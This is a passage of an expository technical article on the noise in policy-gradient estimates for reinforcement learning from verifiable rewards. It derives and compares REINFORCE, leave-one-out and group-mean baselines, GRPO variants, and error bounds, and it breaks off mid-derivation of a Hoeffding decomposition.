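# Noise in per-prompt gradient estimates for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

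## How a gradient is estimated from a few sampled completions

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. For example, a script compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or a test suite runs the model's code. Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an open training recipe. In that recipe, an answer earns a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise.

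Ideally, each training step would change the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient is an average over every text the model might write, so it can't be computed exactly, and training software estimates it from a handful of sampled texts. The estimate is random, so repeating the same step on the same problem with new samples will give a different one.

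### One update

An update starts with a prompt, say a school mathematics question. The model samples K completions for it, each with its own chain of reasoning and its own final answer. K is the group size. A verifier, which is just the checking program, gives completion i a reward rᵢ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software turns the K rewards and K completions into a vector ĝ with one entry per parameter, averages such vectors over a batch of B prompts, and moves the parameters θ a small step along the result:

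θ ← θ + η ĝ

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The next update begins with new prompts and new completions from the slightly changed model. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, describe the whole procedure as stochastic gradient ascent and point out that generating the completions takes most of the compute. This is why groups stay small. Eight completions per prompt is a common choice, and generating sixty-four takes much more compute.

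### From expected reward to the score function

Fix one prompt and write P(y) for the probability that the model, with its current parameters, produces completion y. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ P(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over all possible completions. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is simply the success rate p, the chance that a sampled completion is correct. The verdict on any particular text does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities move when the parameters do, and the gradient is ∇J = Σ ∇P(y) r(y).

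That sum has far more terms than any computer could visit. The way out is a piece of school calculus. Since the derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log P = ∇P / P, one can replace ∇P by P ∇ log P, and the sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

∇J = Σ P(y) r(y) ∇ log P(y) = E[r s], with s = ∇ log P(y).

The vector s, called the score function, points in the direction in parameter space that makes completion y more likely. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so log P(y) is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token, and ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert separates the product into two parts, the direction that makes the output more likely and how good the output was. The verifier supplies only the second part and doesn't need to be differentiable, so a test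 suite that returns pass or fail is enough.

One sampled completion thus gives an estimate, r s, that equals the true gradient on average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for small networks of randomly firing units and named the family of methods REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for the update rule, which multiplies a learning rate, an offset reward and the "characteristic eligibility", Williams's term for the score. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for using the same rule on language models. They reasoned that because the reward arrives only when the text is complete, the whole completion can be treated as a single action, rather than each token as a separate one.

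Being right on average is a weak guarantee. Let g stand for the true gradient. The bias of an estimate ĝ is E[ĝ] − g, the error that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions. Its variance is E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖², the expected squared distance from its own average. The mean squared error (MSE) counts both:

MSE = E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖bias‖² + variance.

REINFORCE has no bias, so its entire error is variance, and that variance can be large.

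### Baselines

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward r before multiplying by the score. The difference r − b is called the advantage. Without a baseline, a wrong answer contributes nothing because its reward is 0, and every right answer raises its own probability, however routine it is. When the baseline is near the success rate, a right answer to an easy question gets little weight and a wrong one gets a lot.

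Subtracting b looks as though it should distort the gradient, but it doesn't. The average score is zero:

E[s] = Σ P(y) ∇ log P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all completions sum to one, so a change that makes some more likely must make others less likely, and s averages to zero. Hence E[b s] = b E[s] = 0 and E[(r − b) s] = E[r s], so subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

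The argument uses only one property of b, which is that it does not depend on the completion whose score it multiplies. It may depend on anything else. The proof in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit: hold the other K − 1 completions for the prompt fixed, and any baseline built out of them is a constant, so averaging over the remaining completion gives zero. The other completions' rewards are lying around anyway, and their mean is an estimate of the success rate. This gives the leave-one-out baseline and its gradient estimate:

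bᵢ = (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

ĝ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) sᵢ

People usually cite *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, for the leave-one-out baseline. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), the same three researchers credited the idea to 2016 work by Mnih and Rezende. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models under the name RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out.

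A simpler option is to subtract the mean r̄ of all K rewards, the completion's own included. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, has a good image for this: "You are graded on a curve that includes your own score." The group mean breaks the independence condition, since r̄ contains the term rᵢ/K. The damage is easy to work out. The rewards of the other completions still contribute nothing on average, while the completion's own share contributes E[rᵢ sᵢ]/K, which is the gradient divided by K. So

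E[(rᵢ − r̄) sᵢ] = ∇J − ∇J/K = ((K − 1)/K) ∇J.

The estimate is biased, but the bias only shortens the expected gradient and does not change its direction. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show by simple algebra that rᵢ − r̄ equals (K − 1)/K times rᵢ − bᵢ in every group, not just on average. With eight completions, the factor is 7/8. The two estimates therefore always point the same way, and a slightly larger learning rate makes them identical. Accordingly, the guide tells readers to expect leave-one-out to be only slightly cleaner.

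This equivalence holds only if every prompt has the same K. If some prompts get four completions and others sixteen, subtracting the group mean multiplies their gradient estimates by 3/4 and 15/16 respectively, and no single learning rate can correct for both.

### A model with one parameter

For an example that can be solved by hand, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and answers a question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function. (Williams used the same model, a "Bernoulli-logistic unit", as a building block.) Differentiating log p gives a score s of 1 − p for a correct answer, and differentiating log(1 − p) gives −p for a wrong one. The true gradient is E[r s] = p(1 − p).

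Now sample K answers, of which k turn out correct. A correct answer has k − 1 correct companions, so its advantage is 1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1) = (K − k)/(K − 1). A wrong answer has advantage −k/(K − 1). Multiply each by its score, add up and divide by K. The terms in p cancel and what remains is

ĝ = k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)).

For a fairly hard question with p = 0.25, the true gradient is 0.1875. A small group of K = 4 completions has five possible outcomes, from zero correct to four correct.

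| Correct answers (k) | Probability | Leave-one-out estimate | Group-mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out estimator is unbiased, so its estimates average exactly 0.1875, though no single group produces that value. Their standard deviation is about 0.133, or 71% of the true gradient. In 32% of groups, all four answers receive the same reward, so the estimate is zero and the model learns nothing about this prompt from those completions.

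The group-mean column averages 0.141, which is three quarters of the true value, but its root mean squared error is lower, at 0.110 against 0.133 for the leave-one-out estimate. Shrinking a noisy estimate towards zero often lowers its MSE, because the drop in variance outweighs the bias. The group mean holds no information that the leave-one-out estimate lacks, so its lower error is not a reason to prefer it. Comparing the MSE of two estimators can mislead unless they are on the same scale.

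The example also shows that a baseline can increase the noise. At p = 0.25, the leave-one-out baseline reduces the standard deviation, which is 0.162 with no baseline, but at p = 0.9 it raises it from 0.015 to 0.125. The score of a correct answer here is 1 − p, which is tiny when the model is nearly always right, whereas the rare wrong answers have large scores and the baseline gives them a large weight. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that, for large groups, the leave-one-out estimate is as good as any whose baseline depends only on the prompt. But they assume that the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward, and the toy model violates this assumption about as strongly as possible. How closely real language models satisfy it is an empirical question.

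The toy example also makes the estimate look more reliable than it would be for a real model. Its estimate never has the wrong sign, because k(K − k) is never negative. In a real model with billions of parameters, the scores of different completions point in different directions, and most of the error can lie in directions unrelated to the true gradient.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the word "bias" in a different sense in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They exclude groups in which every completion got the same reward and ask how far off the advantages are in the rest. On hard prompts, those with p below one half, the mean reward of these mixed groups is too high on average. In the example, it is 0.362, while the true success rate is 0.25. They conclude that training gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit. They also state that the group mean is an unbiased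 estimate of p across all groups, which is consistent with the derivation above.

The example suggests a more modest reading of the result. With the group mean as the baseline, a correct answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.571, well below the ideal 1 − p = 0.75. Multiplying by 4/3 converts the group-mean advantage to the leave-one-out advantage and raises the average to 0.762, slightly above the ideal. At least for correct answers, then, the shortfall comes from the familiar factor (K − 1)/K, which a larger learning rate can offset.

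### How groups replaced the value model

When reinforcement learning came to language models, the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Instead of comparing completions within a group, PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues counted up to four large models in memory at once under PPO: the model being trained, a frozen reference copy, the value model and a reward model that scores the outputs.

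The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which gives two reasons for dropping the value model. The value model needs a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the model being trained. It is also hard to train well, because PPO needs a prediction at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a learned reward model, so the first GRPO run was not RLVR in the present sense. The first method called RLVR, in the *Tulu 3* recipe, paired its verifier with PPO. Later reasoning models used GRPO for RLVR, and Gong and colleagues date GRPO's wide popularity to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in early 2025.

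DeepSeek's original GRPO adds three things to the estimate ĝ above. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, reweights and clips the score terms so that several updates can reuse one batch of completions, and penalizes drift from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues omit all three from their main analysis, and some later variants of GRPO also drop them. One of these variants, Dr. GRPO, keeps the plain group mean, and Han and Hu observe that this makes it practically the same algorithm as RLOO.

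## How bounds on the reward and the score function limit the error

The one-parameter model has an exact formula for its error. A language model has none, but two numbers bound its error whatever its architecture. M is an upper bound on the absolute reward, and S is an upper bound on the norm of a completion's score vector. With rewards of 0 and 1, M is 1. S is much harder to determine because it depends on the network and on how long the completions are.

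The bounds below hold for a single prompt with K independent completions. They apply to the plain gradient estimate, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, clipping or KL penalty.

### Bounds for one prompt

Without a baseline, each completion contributes the vector x = r s, and ĝ is the average of K such vectors. Each has the true gradient g as its mean. Because the completions are independent, the cross terms vanish when one squares the averaged error, which leaves K equal terms divided by K²:

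MSE = E‖x − g‖² / K = (E‖x‖² − ‖g‖²) / K.

Nothing in this line is approximate, so doubling K halves the MSE exactly. The bound comes from two further steps. Drop the subtracted ‖g‖², and replace ‖x‖² = r²‖s‖² by the largest value it could take:

MSE ≤ M² S² / K.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, prove a bound of this form for a batch of B prompts, M²S²/(BK) + M²S²/B, where the second term comes from the random draw of prompts. Their method trains a model to do well on its worst completions, so M has to cover more than the raw reward. If the method targets the worst tenth, for example, the number that multiplies the score includes a factor of ten, which makes M about ten times larger and the bound about a hundred times larger.

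Now subtract the exact expected reward μ = E[r] as a baseline. Each completion contributes (r − μ)s, the mean is still g, and the same two steps give

MSE ≤ Var(r) S² / K.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the variance is p(1 − p). For rewards anywhere between a and b there is a bound that needs no knowledge of p. The variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant, and no reward lies further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint of the range, so Var(r) ≤ (b − a)²/4 and

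MSE ≤ (b − a)² S² / (4K).

In practice nobody knows μ exactly, and estimating it from the same few completions adds some error of its own.

For S = 100, K = 8 and p = 0.1, the bound on the mean squared error is 10,000/8 = 1,250 without a baseline and 0.09 × 10,000/8 = 112.5 with the exact baseline. The corresponding bounds on the root mean squared error are 35.4 and 10.6.

This elevenfold gap overstates the baseline's benefit, because the first bound treats every reward as 1 when only a tenth of the completions receive that reward. Since E[r²] = p for 0/1 rewards, the bound without a baseline can be tightened to p S²/K, which is 125. The baseline multiplies this by 1 − p, which lowers it to 112.5. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, the baseline lowers the bound far more, from 1,125 to 112.5.

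However, reducing the bound doesn't necessarily reduce the error. In the one-parameter model at p = 0.9, the exact baseline cuts the bound for a single completion from 0.729 to 0.073, even though it adds noise. The bound can fall while the noise rises because it is calculated as if every score were as long as the longest.

### Shifting and rescaling the reward

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the true gradient, because the average score is zero, but it does change the noise. With rewards of 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, M is 11 and the bound without a baseline rises from 1,250 to 151,250. The exact baseline removes the constant, so the bound with it is 112.5 for either pair of rewards.

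Multiplying every reward by a constant does not change the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the rewards, for example, doubles both the gradient and the root mean squared error of its estimate, and halving the learning rate restores the original update.

Some verifiers give −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one, which combines the two changes by doubling the 0/1 reward and then subtracting one. On the original scale, this is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of one half. Every completion then has a squared advantage of 1/4, and the bound is S²/(4K), or 312.5 in the example. This is higher than the bound of 125 for plain 0/1 rewards at p = 0.1, but much lower than the 1,125 at p = 0.9.

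### A high-probability version

The MSE is an average over many imagined repetitions, whereas training makes each update once. Markov's inequality gives a guarantee for the single update: the squared error exceeds MSE/δ with probability at most δ. With the exact baseline, then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ S √(Var(r) / (Kδ)).

For δ = 5% in the running example, the error stays below 47.4.

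The factor 1/√δ makes this expensive when δ is very small. McDiarmid's inequality replaces it with a logarithm. Swapping one completion for another moves the estimate by at most 2S/K when rewards are 0 or 1, and an average that depends so little on any one input seldom strays far from its mean. The result, again with probability at least 1 − δ, is

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ (S/√K) (√Var(r) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

This bound is nearly useless with eight completions. At δ = 5% it is 97, but the error can never exceed 100 anyway, because no weighted score is longer than 90 and the gradient E[r s] is no longer than pS = 10. With 800 completions and δ = 0.1%, the bound is 14.2, compared with 33.5 from Markov's inequality. Exponential bounds like this one need larger samples than one prompt's group to be useful.

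*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related argument for estimates that are not plain averages. In GRPO each advantage depends on the whole group, so the K terms are not independent. If replacing one completion still changes the estimate by at most a constant divided by K, the Efron–Stein inequality limits the variance to v/K for some number v. The inequality does not bound any bias, and v can be large when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, in a group of eight wrong answers, changing one to a right answer raises its advantage from 0 to √7, about 2.6.

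### A two-sided bound

A lower bound would be more informative than another upper bound, since it would identify the prompts on which noise is unavoidable. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models that reason about images, gives both bounds. For one completion's gradient estimate with the exact baseline, it places the variance along any direction in parameter space between λ Var(r) and S² Var(r). Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix E[s sᵀ], which equals the smallest mean squared score along any direction.

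The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound doesn't follow from the proof. The proof drops the subtracted gradient term, a step that is valid only for an upper bound. It also treats the size of the score and the size of the reward's deviation as unrelated.

The one-parameter model at p = 0.5 is a counterexample to the claimed lower bound on the variance, which is λ Var(r) = 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A correct answer has advantage 0.5 and score 0.5, and a wrong one has advantage −0.5 and score −0.5. The product is 0.25 in both cases, which is the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

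Even a repaired version would be of little use for a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In its attention layers, scaling up the query weight matrix and scaling down the key weight matrix by the same factor leaves every output unchanged. No completion's score has a component along the direction of that change, so λ is zero and the floor disappears.

Leng and colleagues later sum the upper bound over all d parameters and get d S² Var(r). But the squared length of the whole score vector is at most S² regardless of the number of parameters, so S² Var(r) already bounds the sum. For a model with a billion parameters, their bound is therefore a billion times larger than necessary.

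### What sets the size of a token's score

To choose a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model picks a token with probability q, the derivative of log q with respect to that token's logit is 1 − q. The derivative with respect to any other token's logit is minus that other token's probability.

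The squared length of this vector is (1 − q)² plus the sum of the squares of the other probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1 − q, so their squares add up to at most (1 − q)². The length is therefore at most √2 (1 − q), which never exceeds √2. It gets close to √2 only when the model picks a token with probability near 0 and one other token has nearly all the probability. For a token picked with probability 0.99, the length is at most about 0.014.

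The bound of √2 (1 − q) on a token's score in logit space holds for every language model with a softmax output. But training changes parameters, not logits, and by the chain rule the score in parameter space also depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, so the token's score in parameter space is at most √2 (1 − q) times the Jacobian's largest singular value, which has no universal upper bound.

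*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) bounds the size of a token's gradient with respect to each layer's output. The upper bound is the product of √2 (1 − q), the token's weight in the update, and the largest singular value of each layer above. A corresponding lower bound uses the smallest singular values. The two bounds can be far apart. If every layer's singular values ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, the products across 28 layers would differ by a factor of about 275. The bounds therefore establish the dependence on 1 − q but barely constrain the gradient's size.

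Measurements by Yang and colleagues give firmer support. While training a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, they sorted tokens into four groups by probability q and found that gradient norms over all parameters were roughly proportional to 1 − q. Updating the model on only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than updating it on the likely tokens alone.

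Other measurements also show that the sizes are very uneven. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 had about four times the norm of the full gradient (409%), and the gradient from tokens above 0.8 had half the norm of the full gradient. The gradient from a subset of tokens can be larger than the full gradient if the other tokens partly cancel it, or if it is averaged over fewer tokens. A small minority of tokens therefore determines the value of a single S that covers every token.

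Reducing the influence of rare tokens could lower S. Yang and colleagues do this by giving less weight to low-probability tokens, or by updating on them before the likely ones. On the logic puzzles, the two methods improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results over plain GRPO by 35.9% and 38.5% separately, and by 46.2% together. However, the reweighting biases the gradient estimate, because the effect of a weight that depends on the sampled token does not average out.

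The rare tokens also carry much of the signal. In the first of those measurements, the gradient from tokens below 0.2 made a mean angle of 27.8 degrees with the full gradient, against 42.9 for the likely tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise attributes most of the total gradient to rare tokens, and reports that leaving them out of training makes the model worse. One can reduce the noise from their large scores, but dropping these tokens altogether also loses signal.

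### How the score grows with length

A completion's score is the sum of its token scores. If each token score has norm at most c, the score of a completion with T tokens has norm at most cT, and it reaches that bound only if all the token scores point in the same direction. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) uses this conversion to extend its results from whole completions to tokens.

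On average the token scores cannot line up like that. Given the text so far, the score of the next token has mean zero, for the same reason that a whole completion's score does. Whatever direction the earlier scores took, the next one is on average neutral towards it, so the expected inner product of any two token scores is zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, write out this proof for models that grade videos. The squared lengths then simply add:

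E‖s‖² = E‖s₁‖² + … + E‖s_T‖² ≤ c² T.

The root-mean-square length of the score is therefore at most c√T. The score behaves like a random walk, which is typically about 100 from its starting point after 10,000 steps of length one.

For a reasoning model's completion with T = 10,000 and c = 1, the score's worst-case length is 10,000, while its typical length is at most 100. The MSE bound depends on S², so using the worst-case length instead of a typical length of 100 makes the bound 10,000 times larger. The running example uses the typical value, S = 100. Using the worst case would raise its bound from 112.5 to 1,125,000.

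Using the typical length assumes that the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the squared deviation of the reward. Only then does the quantity to bound, E[(r − μ)²‖s‖²], equal Var(r) times E‖s‖². In principle, the few correct completions could account for nearly all of E‖s‖². Without the assumption, the best guaranteed bound for 0/1 rewards is max(p², (1 − p)²) · E‖s‖²/K. With p = 0.1 and a typical length of 100, that gives 1,012.5 instead of 112.5. The bound still grows only linearly with T, but it no longer has the smaller factor p(1 − p).

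Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that advantage and score are independent, and they derive a GRPO variance that grows at least in proportion to T. Suk and Duan face the same problem when they work out how large a training step can safely be, because token scores average to zero over all completions but not over the correct ones alone. Suk and Duan relate the two averages in a way that introduces a factor of 1/(1 − p), and the curvature term in their analysis then grows with T rather than T².

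He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the growth directly in *VL Norm*. They sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and computed each answer's gradient in the last layer's attention matrices. The squared distance from the average gradient rose in proportion to the answer's length, as expected from the random-walk argument. The main plot is narrow evidence because it covers only one question and one layer, though an appendix adds further examples.

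### What dividing by length changes

The original GRPO divides each completion's gradient by its number of tokens. This reduces the worst-case score from cT to c and the typical score from c√T to c/√T, so long completions typically add less noise than short ones. If all completions had the same length, the division would only rescale the estimate, shrinking the signal and the noise by the same factor.

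He et al. compare three rules for combining gradients from a group of completions with different lengths. GRPO divides each completion's gradient by that completion's length, DAPO (a later variant) divides the group's sum by the total length, and Dr. GRPO divides it by a constant. Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight every completion equally, whereas GRPO gives longer ones less weight. For two completions of 100 and 10,000 tokens, if the variance is proportional to length and both estimate the same gradient, the noise relative to the signal is about five times lower under GRPO's weights than under equal weights.

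GRPO's version also makes the whole update smaller as answers get longer during training. He et al. remove this effect by rescaling the inverse-length weights so they always add up to the same total. They describe the resulting gradient estimate as unbiased, with the least possible variance. On an arithmetic puzzle task, DAPO with this change took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that plain DAPO reached in 1,000.

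The claim of unbiasedness assumes that long and short completions estimate the same gradient. But length is part of the completion, and unlike a baseline, a weight that depends on the completion can bias the estimate. If the long answers are mostly wrong, perhaps because the model's reasoning went astray, dividing by length weakens the push against wrong answers in particular, which can change the direction of the expected update as well as its size. Yang and colleagues left out the division because it favours short responses. The method of He and colleagues also allows a softer weighting, on the grounds that long responses sometimes carry a richer signal, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that all lengths are equally informative.

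Suk and Duan defend the division differently. In their analysis, the largest safe training step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and GRPO's division supplies this factor while Dr. GRPO's constant does not. On this account, the division works as a learning rate that adapts to length, and lowering the learning rate as completions grow could give the same benefit.

### The signal has a ceiling too

The error matters only in comparison with the gradient. Let s⁺ be the mean score of correct completions and s⁻ the mean score of incorrect ones. A correct completion has advantage 1 − p and occurs with probability p, and an incorrect one has advantage −p and occurs with probability 1 − p. So

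g = p(1 − p)s⁺ − (1 − p)p s⁻ = p(1 − p)(s⁺ − s⁻).

Suk and Duan call the difference s⁺ − s⁻ the gradient gap. It points from what the model does when it fails to what it does when it succeeds. The factor p(1 − p) scales the gap in the gradient, and it is close to zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive the bound for GRPO, where dividing by the reward's standard deviation turns p(1 − p) into √(p(1 − p)). If each token's score has norm at most c, the gradient's norm is at most 2cT √(p(1 − p)) for a response of T tokens. The factor T is again the worst case. Because token scores are uncorrelated, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also bounds the norm by c√T. For p = 0.5 and T = 10,000, this lowers the bound from 10,000c to 100c.

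Now put signal and noise together. The squared gradient contains p(1 − p) twice and the bound on the MSE contains it once, so one factor survives:

(signal-to-noise ratio)² ≥ K p(1 − p) ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² / S².

If the gap in the running example has length 5, with S = 100 and p = 0.1, the gradient has length 0.45, and the bound on the root mean squared error with eight completions is 10.6. If the error is close to its bound, it is more than twenty times the gradient, and it would take about 4,400 completions to make the two equal. The error can be this much larger because the gap reflects only how correct completions differ on average from incorrect ones, while the noise includes all the variation between individual completions.

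If ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖/S were the same for all prompts, the squared ratio would be proportional to K p(1 − p). The table shows how many completions a prompt would then need to reach the same ratio as a prompt with p = 0.5.

| Success rate (p) | p(1 − p) | Completions needed, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.1875 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
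| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25.3 |

A prompt with p = 0.05 would thus need about 42 completions to match eight at p = 0.5. The extra completions may be a poor use of compute, since the gradient they help estimate is tiny. The two samples also differ in how often all their rewards agree, in which case an estimate that takes its baseline from the group is exactly zero. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that all K rewards agree with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K. With eight completions, that is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.05. With 42 completions at p = 0.05, it is still 12%.

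The rule also assumes that the gap stays constant, which there is little reason to expect. Mahrooghi and colleagues warn that the gap varies with the question and the model, so p alone doesn't determine the gradient. On hard prompts, for example, a correct answer may depend on unlikely tokens, which have large scores. That would increase both the gap and the noise, with no obvious net effect on their ratio.

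The same algebra shows that the main theorem of Leng and colleagues relies on an assumption that fails for very hard prompts. The theorem guarantees that the expected gain from a training step is at least proportional to the reward variance, and it assumes that every prompt's squared gradient is at least some fixed positive multiple of its reward variance. But g = E[r s] = p s⁺, so the paper's own bound on the score keeps the squared gradient at or below p²S², while the variance is close to p when p is small. As p falls, the squared gradient vanishes faster than the variance, so no fixed multiple can work for all prompts. The theorem may well hold for prompts of middling difficulty.

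### How far to trust M and S

With 0/1 rewards, a bound M on the reward certainly exists. A bound is less certain when the reward includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because that penalty contains the logarithm of a probability ratio, which can be arbitrarily large. Liu and colleagues train with such a penalty and assume that the combined reward stays within a fixed range.

Suk and Duan give a reasonable but limited argument that S is finite. They argue that transformers are smooth functions, so the score is bounded as long as the parameters stay in a bounded region, and that weight decay and gradient clipping keep them there in practice. But clipping only limits the length of each step, and thousands of short steps can still move the parameters far. A more serious limitation is that the argument proves that some finite S exists without indicating how large it is. Without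 a value for S, the bound can show how the error ceiling changes with K, but not whether eight completions are enough.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives formulas for the variance of the Dr. GRPO and RLOO estimates instead of using an upper bound. It reduces the gradient to a single projected number and, under an explicit assumption, expresses the variance of each estimate in terms of the variance of the projected score. Applying the formulas requires measuring that variance, but they don't rely on a worst case.

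Direct measurements of the signal-to-noise ratio are more informative than any of the bounds. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked solutions token by token. They divided the squared length of the mean gradient by the gradient's variance, which gives the square of the ratio used here, and found the result much lower for GRPO throughout training. Their main explanation is that supervised fine-tuning has a target for every token, whereas GRPO has one reward for a whole completion. They also attribute the difference to GRPO's reweighting and clipping, which the bounds above don't cover. Their variance is taken over whole batches, so it includes the noise from the choice of prompts.

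## Three parts of the sampling error: prompts, completions and the baseline

A real update averages over B prompts and K completions per prompt, and it estimates its baseline from the same completions it scores. Bounds for a single prompt with an exact baseline leave out the error from sampling prompts and from estimating the baseline. For the leave-one-out estimate, an exact formula splits the mean squared error into three parts, which come from the choice of prompts, the choice of completions and the estimated baseline. Zhou and colleagues found the structure behind the formula in March 2026 and derived the error up to a remainder of order 1/K². Gong and colleagues published the exact formula in November.

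### The gradient estimate as an average over pairs

Start with one prompt. Under the leave-one-out baseline, the advantage of completion i is its reward minus the mean reward of the others. That equals the average of the differences rᵢ − rⱼ over the K − 1 other completions, so

ĝ = Σ sᵢ(rᵢ − rⱼ) / (K(K − 1)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different completions. Any two completions appear in it twice, once as sᵢ(rᵢ − rⱼ) and once as sⱼ(rⱼ − rᵢ), and these two terms add up to (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ). There are K(K − 1)/2 unordered pairs, so ĝ is the plain average over them of

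hᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ) / 2.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A mixed pair contributes half the difference between the score of the right completion and the score of the wrong one. A group of eight with two right answers, for example, has 28 pairs, of which 12 are mixed. If k of the K completions are right, adding up the mixed pairs gives

ĝ = k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)) × (mean score of the right completions − mean score of the wrong ones).

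This is the sample version of the true gradient p(1 − p)(s⁺ − s⁻). In the one-parameter model, the difference in scores is always 1, so only the fraction from that example remains.

The score has mean zero, so the true gradient E[r s] is the covariance between reward and score. The estimate ĝ is the ordinary sample covariance, with K − 1 in the denominator.

### U-statistics

Hoeffding developed the theory of such averages in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). The theory starts with a kernel, a function of a few observations whose expected value is the quantity one wants to know. Averaging the kernel over every subset of that many observations gives a U-statistic. The U stands for "unbiased", since every term in the average has the right expected value.

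The sample variance is the standard example. For two independent draws x and y, the kernel is (x − y)²/2, and its expected value is the variance. The numbers 1, 3 and 8 form three pairs, with kernel values 2, 24.5 and 12.5. Their average is 13, which matches the usual formula for the sample variance. The kernel of the policy gradient has the same form, except that a difference in scores replaces one of the two factors x − y.

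Using every pair is better than using only some of them. Duchi, Han and Wu (2019) explain why with the Rao–Blackwell theorem in *Lecture 7* of a Stanford statistics course. The order of independent observations carries no information, so averaging an estimate over all possible orders never increases its expected squared error.

Pairs that share a completion are correlated, so the error shrinks more slowly than the number of pairs grows. Eight completions form 28 pairs but are only eight independent draws, so doubling K roughly halves the error rather than quartering it.

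### The Hoeffding decomposition

To find the error of a U-statistic, one separates what each observation contributes alone from what arises only in combination with another. The first step is to hold completion i fixed and average the kernel over the second completion. Multiplying out hᵢⱼ and using E[s] = 0 and E[r s] = g gives

h₁(i) = (sᵢ(rᵢ − μ) + g) / 2,

where μ is the prompt's expected reward. (Zhou and colleagues print this without the g. Gong and colleagues' proof includes it, and without it the next quantity would not average to zero.) Completion i appears in a fraction 2/K of the pairs, so its own contribution to the error is 2(h₁(i) − g)/K, or (sᵢ(rᵢ − μ) − g)/K.

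The second step is to subtract these individual contributions from the kernel. Only cross terms remain, in which the score of one completion multiplies the reward of another. Averaged over the group, the decomposition reads

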